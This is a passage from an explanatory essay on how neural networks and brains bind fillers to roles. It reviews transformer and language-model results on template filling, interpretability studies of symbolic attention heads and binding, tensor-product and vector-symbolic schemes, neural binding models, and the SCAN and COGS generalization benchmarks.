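The trained networks had practised reading and writing the uppercase pairs through "echo" prompts such as "ZW ⇒ ZW", in which the answer repeats a one-symbol question. But they had never moved these pairs around in a template, and this gap in training was enough to lower transformers' scores from near-perfect to less than 1%.

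By definition, a template works for any filler, so on this evidence the networks had not learned templates in the full sense. Smolensky and colleagues conclude that the networks had learned something tied to particular symbols. The networks may instead have learned a general procedure that worked only for some symbols. Attention compares symbols through learned vectors, and training on the echo prompts did little to prepare the uppercase vectors for use in slots. Either way, the networks failed to put a new filler into a familiar pattern, which is supposed to be the easiest kind of novelty.

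The other two tests fit the distinction between continuing a slot and choosing the next one. The transformers scored 63% to 71% with longer fillers, which mostly require more copying, but only 18% to 33% with more slots, which require more decisions about what comes next. Total filler length can't explain this gap. Questions in both tests contained about 16 filler symbols on average, assuming one, two and four were equally common as slot counts and filler lengths, although the questions with seven slots also had more delimiters.

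### Language models on the same task

Large language models have seen far more varied text, and they did better with strange symbols. In September and October 2024, Smolensky and colleagues gave 100 prompts to each of twelve models. GPT-4 scored highest, at 75%, followed by Llama 3.1 405B at 60%. OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview scored 18%.

GPT-4's errors followed the same pattern as those of the small transformers. It scored 97% with two slots of one symbol each, 62% with three slots of mixed lengths and 23% with ten slots. It still scored 89% with ten-symbol fillers when the templates had at most four slots.

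The choice of symbols also mattered. GPT-4 scored 88% when the fillers were English words, 75% with lowercase pairs and 54% with uppercase pairs. One example is enough to determine the answer, but giving GPT-4 four examples raised its score on lowercase pairs from 75% to 96%. GPT-4 therefore had some ability to fill templates with arbitrary symbols but had not mastered the task.

Every model in that comparison has since been superseded. More recently, *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026) reported results on a related task, in which OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20b turned active sentences into the passive with 94% accuracy. The phrases it had to move could be as long as "the swimmer who the polite politician advised". This is harder than some versions of Swap because the model has to find the boundaries of long fillers, but it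 is easier in that the words are English and the model's training data contained many passive sentences.

### Variables inside a language model

*Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yang, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) examined the attention heads of Llama 3 70B while it completed simple patterns, to see whether the model uses anything like slots. In an ABA pattern the third item repeats the first, as in "dax fep dax", and in an ABB pattern it repeats the second, as in "dax fep fep". The model saw two complete examples and the first two items of a third. If the complete examples were ABA and the third began "lug wif", the correct answer was "lug".

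The real items were random tokens, the words or pieces of words that a language model reads as units, so the model could not rely on associations between particular words. Llama 3 70B got 95% right. Llama 3.1 70B, a closely related model, had scored only 12% on the templatic generation task, which suggests that filling a template is much easier when every filler is a single token in a fixed place.

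Yang and colleagues found three groups of heads:

- Symbol abstraction heads, in the early layers, turn a token into a variable. At the second "dax" in "dax fep dax", they attend to the first "dax" and pass on where it stood in the example, mostly leaving out which word it was.
- Symbolic induction heads, in the middle layers, use the variables in the examples to predict the next variable.
- Retrieval heads, in later layers, find the token that holds this variable in the unfinished example.

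This is close to the hand-written procedure of labelling the fillers, choosing the next slot and fetching what is in it. Across all heads, the scores that identify symbolic induction heads were only weakly correlated (0.13) with those that identify ordinary induction heads, as one would expect if choosing a role and continuing a string are separate operations.

### Changing the variable and watching the answer

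The best evidence for these roles comes from experiments that change the model's internal activity. Researchers run the model on two prompts, copy some of the activity from one run into the other, and see how the answer changes. This is called patching. A simplified version of the main experiment uses these prompts:

- Prompt 1: dax fep dax, lug wif …
- Prompt 2: fep dax dax, wif lug …

The first is ABA and the second is ABB, but both examples end in "dax" and both prompts have the answer "lug". Suppose we take the output of a head at the last "dax" in prompt 2 and put it into prompt 1. If the head only encodes the word "dax", nothing should change. If it encodes the variable, the model should treat prompt 1 as ABB and answer "wif", which isn't the right answer to either prompt.

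Patching the heads shifted the model's preferences in this direction. To test whether the heads were necessary, Yang and colleagues also switched them off, starting with those that had the largest effects. The probability of the correct answer quickly fell to zero. When they switched off the least relevant heads in the same layers, they had to switch off almost all of them to lower the probability as much.

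So the heads contribute to the answer, but it is less clear that they represent variables in general. With only two patterns, the last item of an example is a B exactly when the pattern is ABB. The patch therefore can't show whether the heads represent "this token is a B" or "this is an ABB problem". The second would be much simpler, since a single yes-or-no signal could carry it.

The variables also retain some information about the tokens. Yang and colleagues suggest that this might explain why content affects the reasoning of language models. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, point out that knowledge of the world interferes with judgements of logical validity in both people and language models. Some dependence on content therefore doesn't show that a model lacks a human-like ability, although a fall from 99.97% to 0.7%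 would be hard to find in people.

### Binding several things at once

To fill a template with many slots, a model must keep track of which items belong together. Jiahai Feng and Jacob Steinhardt found in 2023 that a language model does this with something like numbered tags. Given "K lives in WA. J lives in MD.", the model adds one tag to the vectors for K and WA and another to the vectors for J and MD. When asked where J lives, it can look for the place with the same tag as J.

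Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, show that longer lists make things messier. They studied nine models with between 2 and 72 billion parameters, using pairs of prompts like these:

| | Prompt that receives the patch | Prompt that supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ann loves ale | Joe loves ale |
| 2 | Joe loves jam | Ann loves pie |
| 3 | Pete loves pie | Pete loves jam |
| 4 | Tim loves tea | Tim loves tea |
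| Question | What does Tim love? | What does Ann love? |

Without a patch, the model answers the left-hand prompt with "tea". Gur-Arieh and colleagues replaced the vector at the end of that prompt with the one from the right-hand prompt, just before the model retrieves its answer. If the vector encodes a position, "second in the list", the model should answer "jam". If it encodes the person, Ann, the answer should be "ale", which Ann loves in the left-hand prompt. If it points directly to the thing, the answer should be "pie".

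The models used all three methods. In lists of 20 groups, position determined the answer near the beginning and the end, but accounted for only about 20% of answers in the middle. Many of the remaining answers came from positions close to the right one, which suggests that the models represented position only roughly there. The other two methods made up for some of this imprecision. A formula combining all three agreed 95% with the models' predictions of the next word.

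The direct pointer solves a problem with the direction of attention, although it looks redundant. In "Tim loves tea", the position of "tea" can store information about Tim, but the position of "Tim" can't store anything about tea, which comes later. The direct pointer gives the model another way to find Tim when it has to answer "Who loves tea?"

These models retrieve the tenth of 20 variables less reliably than the first, whereas a computer program retrieves both equally reliably. Positions blur together in long lists, which may be one reason GPT-4 did so much worse with ten slots than with two. This connection is only plausible, because nobody patched GPT-4's activations in those tests.

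A transformer also has to update its bindings when the facts change. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) tests this with boxes whose contents change as objects are removed or moved. In CodeLlama-13B, editing an internal tag that marks an object as present had the intended effect on that object, at least in prompts without moves. But the edit often affected other objects too, so the bindings were not fully independent.

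McCoy and colleagues described the model's vectors in terms of tensor products and used this description to change a word's role in a sentence. Starting from "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", they changed "clever" from the subject's adjective to the object's. The model then behaved as if it had read "the doctor helped the clever lawyer". This is how a binding should work, since a word's role can change while the word stays the same.

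### Where the variables come from

Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, studied what in training produces such variables. They trained small networks on ABA and ABB patterns and varied the training data. To test for variables, they calculated the average difference between the network's activity for A and for B at the last item of the example. They then added this difference to the activity in new problems and counted how often the answer flipped to the one the other pattern requires.

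More varied training data made the answer flip more often. With 200 different training examples it almost never flipped, and with 100,000 it always did. With a vocabulary of 100 tokens and two patterns, it flipped in only 5% of cases, although the network solved new problems well. When the network was trained on ten patterns with the same vocabulary, it flipped in 95%.

In another experiment, Li and Webb restricted some tokens to one role. In the most extreme case, half of the tokens served only as A and the other half only as B. The networks still solved almost all new problems of the same kind, but the flip rate fell from 98% to nearly zero. The networks had learned a shortcut, because a token's identity now determined its role. When Li and Webb reversed the roles at test, networks with a vocabulary of 100 tokens failed, while networks with much larger vocabularies succeeded.

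This may help explain the failure with uppercase symbols, because the echo prompts had also restricted each uppercase pair to a single use. If Li and Webb's finding extends to longer templates, training with a larger and more varied set of symbols should make slot filling depend less on the particular symbols. However, unlike the uppercase pairs, Li and Webb's tokens had appeared in the same task before.

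Attention was not necessary. A plain feedforward network, which receives the whole sequence as one long list of numbers, reached a flip rate of 100% in all five runs, though it took about twice as many training steps as the transformer to learn the task. The fixed input format helps explain this result. Every input had five tokens, so the third was always the last item of the example, and the network never had to find the boundaries of a slot. In Swap, by contrast, the boundaries move from one prompt to the next.

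Transformers can fill even a template this small in more than one way. The small transformers developed symbol abstraction heads, as Llama 3 70B did, but not symbolic induction heads or retrieval heads. Instead, they kept the two tokens of the unfinished example in separate neural subspaces, which are sets of directions in the activity of many units. Depending on the pattern, later layers rotated these subspaces so that the right token ended up where the network reads its output.

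### More than one template

In the templatic generation task, no slot may appear twice in an answer, which rules out even simple templates such as "x blicket ⇒ x x x". Smolensky and colleagues made this restriction to keep the matching simple. The rule for continuing a slot searches for the last symbol written, and if symbols were repeated, the search could find several matches.

To cover recursion and the combination of several templates, which the task also leaves out, Smolensky and colleagues propose a harder one in which the prompt defines several functions, such as swap(x, y) → y x and twice(x) → x x, and then nests them:

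swap(twice(a b), swap(c, d))

Here c is the first argument of the inner swap and also part of the second argument of the outer one. A single slot label per symbol can't record both. A second label would solve the problem for this expression, but another level of nesting would need a third.

They propose letting the network write out intermediate results. It copies the parts it can't yet resolve and evaluates those it can, giving swap(a b a b, d c). On the next round it evaluates the outer swap and gets d c a b a b. It therefore only ever has to fill templates whose slots contain plain strings, however deeply the original expression was nested. In 2024 they had preliminary results suggesting that their rules extend to this task.

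They also prove that their rule language can express any computation a Turing machine can perform, including recursion of any depth. But the proof relies on blocks of layers that repeat as many times as needed, and a standard transformer has a fixed number of layers. The proof also concerns hand-written weights. Trained networks often fail to combine rules they can apply separately, even if suitable weights exist.

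## How fillers are bound to roles and nested structures are built

The hand-written transformer keeps a separate vector for every symbol and writes a slot label into it. As far as anyone knows, a brain doesn't set aside a fresh group of neurons for each word it hears, so it needs another way to record which filler has which role. Neuroscientists call this the binding problem.

### The binding problem

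Suppose a brain has one group of neurons for John, one for Mary, one for the subject role and one for the object role. "John saw Mary" and "Mary saw John" both activate all four groups, so knowing which groups are active isn't enough to tell who saw whom. The same problem arises in vision, where a red square beside a blue triangle activates the same colour and shape neurons as a blue square beside a red triangle.

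One way to bind a filler to a role is to have separate neurons for each pair, such as John-as-subject. The main problem is that nothing connects John-as-subject with John-as-object, so what a learner learns about one doesn't carry over to the other. The number of pairs is a smaller problem, since 50,000 words and three roles make only 150,000.

Another answer is to strengthen the connection between John and the subject role whenever a sentence requires it. Senoussi, Verbeke and Verguts (2022), in *Time-Based Binding as a Solution to and a Limitation for Flexible Cognition*, point out that these connections accumulate. After "Tom buys a book" and "Mehdi buys a bottle", the subject role is connected to both Tom and Mehdi. After a few more sentences, every role is connected to every filler. The old connections would have to disappear as fast as the new ones form, and it is unclear whether real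 synapses can change that quickly.

Three questions help to compare the proposed solutions. Can the scheme bind an item to a role that the item has never filled? Can it hold two copies of one item, as in "the small tree to the left of the big tree"? And can it nest, so that a whole structure fills a role in a larger one?

### Tensor products

Smolensky (1990), in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, proposes binding fillers to roles by multiplication. Each filler and each role is a list of numbers that represent the activity of a group of units. The network multiplies every number in the filler by every number in the role and arranges the results in a grid, called the tensor product and written ⊗. To hold several bindings at once, it adds their grids together.

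Let the roles be subject = (1, 0) and object = (0, 1), and the fillers be John = (1, 2) and Mary = (3, 1). The verb would need a third role, so this example leaves it out.

```
John ⊗ subject  +  Mary ⊗ object  =  John saw Mary
     1  0               0  3              1  3
     2  0               0  1              2  1

Mary ⊗ subject  +  John ⊗ object  =  Mary saw John
     3  0               0  1              3  1
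     1  0               0  2              1  2
```

The two sentences now have different grids. Without roles, adding John and Mary would give (4, 3) for both.

To recover the subject, the network multiplies each row by the subject vector, entry by entry, and adds up the products. For "John saw Mary", the first row gives 1×1 + 3×0 = 1 and the second gives 2×1 + 1×0 = 2. The result is (1, 2), the vector for John. The same calculation on the other grid gives (3, 1), the vector for Mary.

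With these roles, each column is a register for one role. The scheme also works when the role patterns overlap. If object is (0.6, 0.8), the grid for "John saw Mary" has the rows (2.8, 2.4) and (2.6, 0.8). Multiplying the rows by the subject vector now gives (2.8, 2.6), which is John plus an intrusion of 0.6 times Mary. Smolensky shows that for role vectors of equal length, the size of this intrusion is the cosine of the angle between them. Multiplying the rows by (1, −0.75) instead gives exactly (1, 2), which is John, because (1, −0.75) gives 1 when multiplied with subject and 0 with object. Such a vector exists as long as no role vector is a weighted sum of the others.

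Overlapping patterns let the same units represent any number of roles, whereas a network with separate registers can never have more roles than registers. Accuracy falls gradually as bindings are added. By Smolensky's formula, if the role vectors are random lists of 100 numbers, one role intrudes on another by about 8% on average, so at about 13 bindings the intrusions add up to the strength of the correct filler. This estimate is pessimistic because it ignores that positive and negative errors partly cancel.

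Multiplication works for any filler, so an item can take a role it has never had. It can also represent "John saw John", by putting John in both columns. But adding "John saw Mary" to "Bill saw Sue" gives the same grid as adding "John saw Sue" to "Bill saw Mary". Fodor and Pylyshyn criticised networks that represent thoughts as sets of features for this same confusion. To avoid it, the network needs roles inside roles, such as "subject of the first sentence".

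### Roles inside roles

In "Ann knows that John saw Mary", the object of "knows" is a whole sentence. John is therefore the subject of the object, and the network binds him twice:

Ann ⊗ subject + (John ⊗ subject + Mary ⊗ object) ⊗ object

When the product is multiplied out, John's term is John ⊗ subject ⊗ object. Terms of different depth have different sizes, so they occupy separate groups of units. The network retrieves who saw Mary by first unbinding the outer object, which returns the grid for "John saw Mary", and then unbinding the subject of that grid, which gives John. The same operation works at every level, as Fodor and Pylyshyn required of a physical symbol system.

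A few roles are enough to encode trees of any shape. Smolensky uses only the roles "left" and "right" to encode trees in which every fork has two branches. He also proves that joining two trees into one and extracting either branch are fixed linear operations, so the same connection weights work whatever the trees contain.

The drawback is size, because each level multiplies the number of units by the size of a role vector. *Compositional Distributional Cognition* (2016) gives the number of dimensions needed for symbols at depth d as

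F × Rᵈ,

where F is the size of a filler and R the size of a role. In the example both are 2, so the network needs 4 units at depth one, 8 at depth two and 64 at depth five. With 100 units for a filler and 10 for a role, it needs 1,000 at depth one and 10 million at depth five. According to *How to Build Marcus's Algebraic Mind* (2026), Gary Marcus arrived at a figure of the same order for five levels and called the scheme "not impossible but not terribly plausible either". That seems fair. Ten million units would fit into a human brain, but depth eight would take 10 billion, which is more than a tenth of the brain's neurons.

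### Compressing the grid

In the early 1990s Tony Plate proposed a compressed version called holographic reduced representations. It belongs to a family of methods known as vector symbolic architectures, which bind and combine symbols by arithmetic on long vectors. Plate replaced the tensor product with circular convolution, which, as *A Survey on Hyperdimensional Computing aka Vector Symbolic Architectures, Part I* (2021) explains, squeezes the grid back to the size of a single vector. For a filler f and a role r, number k of the result is

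(f ⊛ r)ₖ = Σⱼ fⱼ rₖ₋ⱼ,

where the positions wrap round from the end of the list to the beginning.

In the small example, this means adding up the diagonals of the grid. "John saw Mary" becomes (1+1, 3+2) = (2, 5), and "Mary saw John" becomes (3+2, 1+1) = (5, 2). The results still differ, and each takes two numbers instead of four. A nested sentence would also take two numbers.

Recovery is now only approximate. With these vectors, unbinding the subject of "John saw Mary" returns (2, 5), which is John's (1, 2) plus a leftover (1, 3) from Mary. A clean-up step then compares the result with every known item and chooses the one closest in direction, which is John, with a cosine of 0.997 against 0.65 for Mary. Two numbers per vector are far too few to make this reliable with more people, so practical systems use long random vectors.

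*Linearithmic Clean-up for Vector-Symbolic Key-Value Memory with Kroneker Rotation Products* (2025) reports Plate's results that the capacity of such vectors grows in proportion to their length, and that unbinding is correct only on average, which makes clean-up essential. *Geodesic Flow Matching for Denoising High-Dimensional Structured Representations* (2026) reports that the noise also grows in proportion to the number of stored items. By contrast, *Vector symbolic architectures for context-free grammars* (2020) notes that tensor products of basis vectors lose no information.

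Clean-up can also return only what is already in its store, so the system can't retrieve a new word until someone adds it. Nested phrases are harder to handle because storing every phrase would bring back the list that composition was supposed to replace, but unpacking a phrase without cleaning up its parts lets noise build up from level to level.

Circular convolution also ignores order, so "subject of the object" and "object of the subject" have the same code. It would bind John in the same way in "Ann knows that John saw Mary" and "that Mary saw John surprised Ann". Some alternatives in the survey bind by matrix multiplication, in which order matters.

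### Do trained networks use tensor products?

McCoy and colleagues tested whether ordinary networks learn this kind of representation. They fitted a formula made of role vectors, filler vectors and a linear transformation to a network's internal vectors, then fed the formula's output into the rest of the network in place of the real vectors. In recurrent networks trained to reverse lists of up to six letters, a formula that recorded each letter's position from both ends produced the right answer at least 99.98% of the time. A formula that recorded only which letters were present did very badly. Tensor products also gave close approximations in seven language models.

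The formula might still have contained a separate code for each pair, such as "C in third place". To check, the researchers fitted it without any examples of certain pairs, then tested it on those pairs. If each pair had its own code, the formula would have to guess the order of the three letters in a list with three missing pairs, and only one of the six possible orders would be right. In nearly all the networks, the formula did clearly better than guessing. These networks must therefore combine letters or words with roles in a regular way.

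However, the pairs were withheld only when fitting the formula, and the networks had already trained on them. So the result doesn't show that a network can handle a pair it has never trained on, and many experiments have found that networks can't. McCoy and colleagues suggest that both findings could be true if networks have regular representations only for the combinations they have trained on. Similarly, a table of word vectors might place "queen" exactly at king − man + woman, but if "queen" had been missing from the training text, the table would have no useful vector for it.

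These tests used simple fillers and roles, with no roles inside roles. Circular convolution is also a special case of the formula, so a good fit doesn't show which of these schemes a network uses.

### Binding by timing

Neurons can also mark a binding by when they fire. The neurons for John fire together with those for the subject role, a moment later the neurons for Mary fire with those for the object role, and the cycle repeats. An item can take a new role by firing at the same time as that role's neurons. The binding is also easy to undo, because there is no connection to remove. Replay, in which brain activity runs quickly through a sequence of places or steps, may be another way to bind items to roles through timing.

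Timing limits how many bindings a brain can hold. Senoussi and colleagues calculate that the number of bindings n must satisfy n < d/e, where d is the length of the cycle and e is the gap needed between neighbouring groups. For example, a 150-millisecond cycle with 30-millisecond gaps can hold four bindings. They suggest that this limit is why people can keep only a few new items in working memory.

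The best-known model of this kind is SHRUTI, which Lokendra Shastri and Venkat Ajjanagadde published in 1993. Given "John gives Mary a book", it infers that Mary owns a book. The node for John fires in time with the node for "giver", Mary's with "recipient" and the book's with "given object". Van der Velde and de Kamps (2015), in *The necessity of connection structures in neural models of variable binding*, traced how the model gets from these pairings to its conclusion. Detectors respond to each pair that fires together, and jointly they activate a node that stands for the whole fact that John gives Mary a book. "Mary gives John a book" needs a different node with its own connections. This is reasonable in SHRUTI, which is a model of long-term memory, but a new sentence has no such node.

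Van der Velde and de Kamps defend a rival model, and their criticism counts against SHRUTI more than against binding by timing in general. A network could learn to read out whatever fires with "recipient" without a node for the whole sentence, and Senoussi and colleagues propose something similar. But some set of connections still has to detect the timing, and signals sent at the same time may arrive at different times if one has further to travel.

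Timing can represent a small tree and a big tree together, because the neurons for "tree" can fire twice per cycle, once with "small" and once with "big". It has more trouble with two sentences, because if the neurons for John and Bill both fire with "subject", and those for Mary and Sue both fire with "object", nothing shows who saw whom. LISA, a model of reasoning by analogy that also uses timing, represents "Mary knows that Bill loves Mary" by adding a node for the embedded proposition. This again leaves unexplained where the nodes for a new sentence come from.

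### Temporary connections

Van der Velde and de Kamps prefer a model they call a neural blackboard, in which the wiring stays in place and the brain briefly opens parts of it. Every noun is connected to each of a small number of "noun assemblies" (N1, N2 and so on), and verbs are similarly connected to verb assemblies. A gate on each connection blocks activity until a control signal opens it.

For "Tom owns a book", gates open between "Tom" and the assembly N1, "own" and the assembly V1, and "book" and the assembly N2. Further gates link N1 to V1 as its subject and N2 to V1 as its object. The question "What does Tom own?" activates "Tom", "own" and their assemblies. A control signal then opens the gate from the verb to its object, and activity flows through N2 to "book". The bindings last only while the neurons that control the gates stay active, so the same assemblies can soon encode another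 sentence.

The assemblies connect words indirectly, as hub airports connect towns that have no direct flights between them. With 10,000 nouns and 10 noun assemblies, the blackboard needs 100,000 gated connections, whereas connecting every pair of nouns directly would take about 50 million.

A familiar noun can connect to any noun assembly, whatever roles it has had before. If a sentence mentions two trees, two noun assemblies can both connect to "tree". An entirely new word is harder because it has no connections yet. Van der Velde and de Kamps give the example of a speaker who mentions a granddaughter called Sonnet. They propose a second blackboard that combines familiar speech sounds into the new word, which can then connect to the first blackboard. An embedded sentence needs its own assemblies, so the number available limits nesting.

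The blackboard relies heavily on its control signals, because the right gates can open only if some other process has already identified Tom as the subject. Van der Velde and de Kamps accept that people can bind words only into the kinds of structure they have learned, and compare this with speech sounds, which people combine easily only in languages they know.

### Pointers in the prefrontal cortex

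In 2013 Trenton Kriete and colleagues proposed a scheme that uses the prefrontal cortex and the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain. The prefrontal cortex holds information in working memory, and the basal ganglia help control what enters and leaves working memory.

One patch of prefrontal neurons holds the word "John". Another patch, which belongs to the subject role, holds the location of the first patch instead of the word itself. When the task is to name the subject, the basal ganglia use this location to open the first patch's output. Programmers call this indirection, and they call the stored location a pointer.

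The network has to learn to use a small number of addresses, rather than every pairing of a word with a role. An address works the same way whatever its patch contains, so the simulated network could generalise to words in roles they had not filled during training. Two patches can hold the same word. If an address could also lead to a set of further addresses, the scheme could represent nested structures, but the simulations used short sentences with a fixed set of roles.

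### Dynamic fields for nested phrases

Sabinasz, Richter and Schöner (2023), in *Neural dynamic foundations of a theory of higher cognition*, built a model that picks out objects in a visual scene from a nested description. Its basic component is a dynamic field, a population of neurons laid out along a dimension such as colour or position. Each neuron excites its neighbours and inhibits neurons further away. A peak of activity can therefore outlast the input that caused it, which makes the field a working memory.

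In their main example, a blue ball approaches a big tree, and this tree is left of the lake and right of the house. The model gives each object and each relation a numbered index:

| Index | What the model binds to it |
|---|---|
| Object 1 | ball, blue |
| Object 2 | tree, big |
| Object 3 | lake |
| Object 4 | house |
| Relation 1 | left of: object 2 relative to object 3 |
| Relation 2 | right of: object 2 relative to object 4 |
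| Action 1 | approach: object 1 approaches object 2 |

The model first finds the lake and stores its position, then does the same for the house. Next it looks for a big tree to the left of one and to the right of the other. Finally it checks whether a blue ball is approaching that tree. To test "left of", it shifts the scene so that the reference object is in the centre, so one circuit works anywhere in the picture.

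In "the small tree to the left of the big tree", "tree" appears at two indices. One object can also have two roles. If a tree is left of a lake and the lake is left of a house, the lake's single index appears in both relations.

Each extra level of description adds one object and one relation to the model's lists, whereas with tensor products it multiplies the size of the whole representation. But each list has only four places, a number that Sabinasz and colleagues chose to match work on visual working memory. They suggest that people may have a similar limit. The model as it stands also can't nest a whole statement as the object of "knows", because only objects can take part in relations and actions.

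The simulation starts with all these fields already filled. Sabinasz and colleagues don't model how a listener gets from the words to the indices, or how the wiring develops. They also acknowledge that a brain could hardly connect hundreds of thousands of concepts to a single set of indices, and suggest it may have several sets for different subjects.

### From filling slots to building structures

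Most of these schemes can bind an item to a new role and hold two copies of it. They differ much more in how they nest:

| Scheme | Item new to the role | Two copies of one item | Nesting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tensor products | Yes | Yes | Yes, but each level multiplies the size |
| Circular convolution | Yes, if the clean-up store contains the item | Yes, with noise | Yes, but noise builds up |
| Timing | Yes, but SHRUTI needs a stored fact | Yes, at separate moments | Only with extra nodes |
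| Blackboard | Yes | Yes, in separate assemblies | Until the assemblies run out |
| Pointers | Yes | Yes, in separate patches | Possible in principle |
| Dynamic fields | Yes | Yes, at separate indices | Descriptions of up to four objects |

A system can pass the first two tests with only two roles, so it may just be filling the template "subject saw object".

In *Learning to perform role-filler binding with schematic knowledge* (2021), Chen, Lu and colleagues found the same limit in trained networks. The networks read short stories about an evening at a coffee shop and then had to name the person in a given role, such as the poet. Every story followed one of 24 sequences of events. Some networks trained with only six fillers per role, while others received new random vectors as fillers in every story.

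When trained on varied enough fillers, two kinds of network with an extra memory learned to recall fillers that weren't in their training stories. In one, the memory was a matrix of fast-changing connections. This is close to a tensor product, since Smolensky had pointed out that the numbers in his grid could also be connection strengths. But the networks failed when a test story's structure was very different from that of the training stories. They had learned to bind almost anything to the roles they knew, but this didn't help them handle a new arrangement of roles.

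To build new structures, a system must be able to use a finished structure as a filler, and then use the result as a filler in turn. Tensor products do this by multiplication, and pointers could do it by storing a structure's address. The system also needs a procedure for deciding which words belong together and which role each group takes. In the toy language, a tensor product can store either reading of "dax zup fep blicket", but it has no way to choose between them. In Smolensky's work, the modeller supplies the structure in advance, as do Sabinasz and colleagues in theirs, and the blackboard depends on control signals that already reflect the structure.

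A system might correctly store the tree for (dax blicket) zup fep and still fail to produce the answer because it cannot apply the two rules in turn.

### Evidence from the brain

There is no direct neural evidence for the particular way any of these schemes binds words to roles. The existing evidence concerns parts of the schemes or simpler kinds of binding.

In the strongest causal result that van der Velde and de Kamps cite, Jane Wang and colleagues (2014) used repeated magnetic stimulation to strengthen the connectivity between the hippocampus, a structure important for memory, and part of the parietal cortex. People then remembered arbitrary pairs of faces and words better for up to 24 hours. This suggests that existing pathways can bind new combinations. But the face and the word in a pair have no distinct roles, so the experiment shows association rather than binding to roles such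 as subject and object.

Van der Velde and de Kamps admit that there is less evidence for the blackboard itself. They cite a brain-imaging study by Christophe Pallier and colleagues, in which some areas responded to the structure of sentences even when the words were meaningless. This fits a separation of structure from content, but provides no evidence about gates.

Brain rhythms are easy to find, and Senoussi and colleagues cite a long line of research linking them to memory. But van der Velde and de Kamps point out that an experimenter who sees two neurons firing together is observing from outside the brain, and still has to show that other neurons use the timing.

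The pointer model builds on real loops between the prefrontal cortex and the basal ganglia, but their existence doesn't show that they carry addresses. To support their indices, Sabinasz and colleagues cite prefrontal neurons that respond to both an item's location and its rank in a sequence, though they call this evidence indirect. The same neurons would also fit a tensor product of location and rank. McCoy and colleagues propose using their method to look for tensor products in brain recordings, but haven't yet done so. Other recordings and scans show activity that depends on an item's role, but we would expect that under nearly all of these schemes.

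## New words against new sentence structures: SCAN, COGS and tests of length

Researchers can't yet use brain recordings to distinguish between the binding schemes, but they can test what a learner can do more directly with artificial networks. They train a network on some sentences, then test it on others that are new in only one way. Much of the debate since 2017 has centred on two benchmarks of this kind, SCAN and COGS.

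### SCAN: a new verb and longer commands

Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, built SCAN from 13 English words. A network reads a command and writes out the actions:

| Command | Actions |
|---|---|
| jump left | LTURN JUMP |
| jump opposite left | LTURN LTURN JUMP |
| jump around right | RTURN JUMP, four times over |
| jump thrice | JUMP JUMP JUMP |
| walk after jump left | LTURN JUMP WALK |

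"After" works like zup in the toy language, because the second part of the command comes first in the answer. The grammar has no recursion, so the language is finite, with 20,910 commands. Lake and Baroni trained recurrent networks of 180 designs and divided the commands into training and test sets in several ways:

| Split | Commands held back for the test | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random | a random fifth | 99.8% |
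| Add "turn left" | all longer commands with "turn left" | 90.3% |
| Add "jump" | all longer commands with "jump" | 1.2% |
| Length | all commands that take 24 to 48 actions (training stopped at 22) | 20.8% |

The random split was easy because most commands join two simpler ones with "and" or "after", and the simpler ones were nearly always in the training set. One network got about 93% right even when trained on only 4% of the commands.

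The best network got almost none of the commands in the "jump" split right, although these should be easy too. Its training included "walk twice", "run twice" and "look twice", as well as "jump" on its own, so "jump twice" only puts a new filler into an old template. The network's internal state for "run" was close to its state for "look" (a cosine of 0.73), but the nearest neighbour of "jump" had a cosine of only 0.15. This suggests that the network had not grouped "jump" with the other verbs, and so could not apply what it had learned about them to "jump".

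"Turn left" did better because its action, LTURN, also occurred in the answers to other commands, such as "walk left", whereas JUMP occurred only in the answer to "jump". The small transformers that failed with uppercase symbols were similarly trained on those symbols only in isolation.

Arguably, nothing in the training data shows that jumping is the same sort of action as walking, so Lake and Baroni added some longer "jump" commands to the training set. With 8 of them the network got 38% of the remaining ones right, with 16 it got 78%, and with 32 it got 88%. The network learned to use the verb gradually, whereas a learner with a rule should need very few examples.

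The length split also tests new combinations of words. "Walk around left" takes eight actions, so "walk around left thrice" takes 24, which is too long for the training set. The training set therefore had no examples of "around" with "thrice" for any of the four verbs. A network could fail on such a command because the combination is unfamiliar or because the answer is long.

Later studies questioned how well SCAN measures what it was designed to measure. In *Jump to better conclusions*, Bastings, Baroni and colleagues (2018) had networks recover commands from actions, and found that success on SCAN didn't guarantee success on this reversed task. *Rearranging the Familiar* (2018) avoided the isolated verb and tested only new arrangements of familiar words, such as "jump around right". The networks still didn't learn the rules. Convolutional networks, which combine neighbouring words layer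 by layer, did better, but *Compositionality decomposed* notes that their errors were unsystematic.

All these scores are now out of date. In 2020 Jacob Andreas published a data augmentation method that creates extra training examples by swapping fragments that occur in similar contexts. It cut the error rate on some SCAN tests by up to 87%, but the program that creates the extra examples does part of the composing instead of the network.

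In 2022 Denny Zhou and colleagues got code-davinci-002, an OpenAI language model, to score at least 99% on every SCAN split, including length. They gave it 14 examples that break a long command into shorter ones and build the answer step by step from the answers to those. With ordinary step-by-step prompts the same model scored 16%. SCAN may well have been in the model's training data, which came from the public internet, but the 16% score makes it unlikely that the model had memorised the answers.

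### COGS: a new word or a new structure

SCAN's grammar is too small to say much about sentence structure. In Kim and Linzen's *COGS*, a network translates English sentences into logical formulas. Its training set has deliberate gaps, and each of 21 types of test sentence falls into one of them. Eighteen types are lexical and three are structural. Here is one of each:

| | Lexical | Structural |
|---|---|---|
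| Training | A hedgehog ate the cake. | Noah ate the cake on the plate. |
| Test | The baby liked the hedgehog. | The cake on the table burned. |
| Correct formula | `*baby(x1); *hedgehog(x4); like.agent(x2, x1) AND like.theme(x2, x4)` | `*cake(x1); *table(x4); cake.nmod.on(x1, x4) AND burn.theme(x5, x1)` |

The asterisk stands for "the", and each number gives a word's position in the sentence, counting from zero. The agent performs the action, the theme undergoes it, and "nmod" links a noun to its modifier.

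In training, "hedgehog" appears only as a subject, but many sentences have the form "the x liked the y", so a test sentence with "hedgehog" as the object fits a known template. Phrases like "on the plate" modify only objects in training, so no training sentence has the structure of "the cake on the table burned". The noun just before "burned" is "table", so a network that has learned to treat the noun just before the verb as its subject will interpret the sentence as saying that the table burned.

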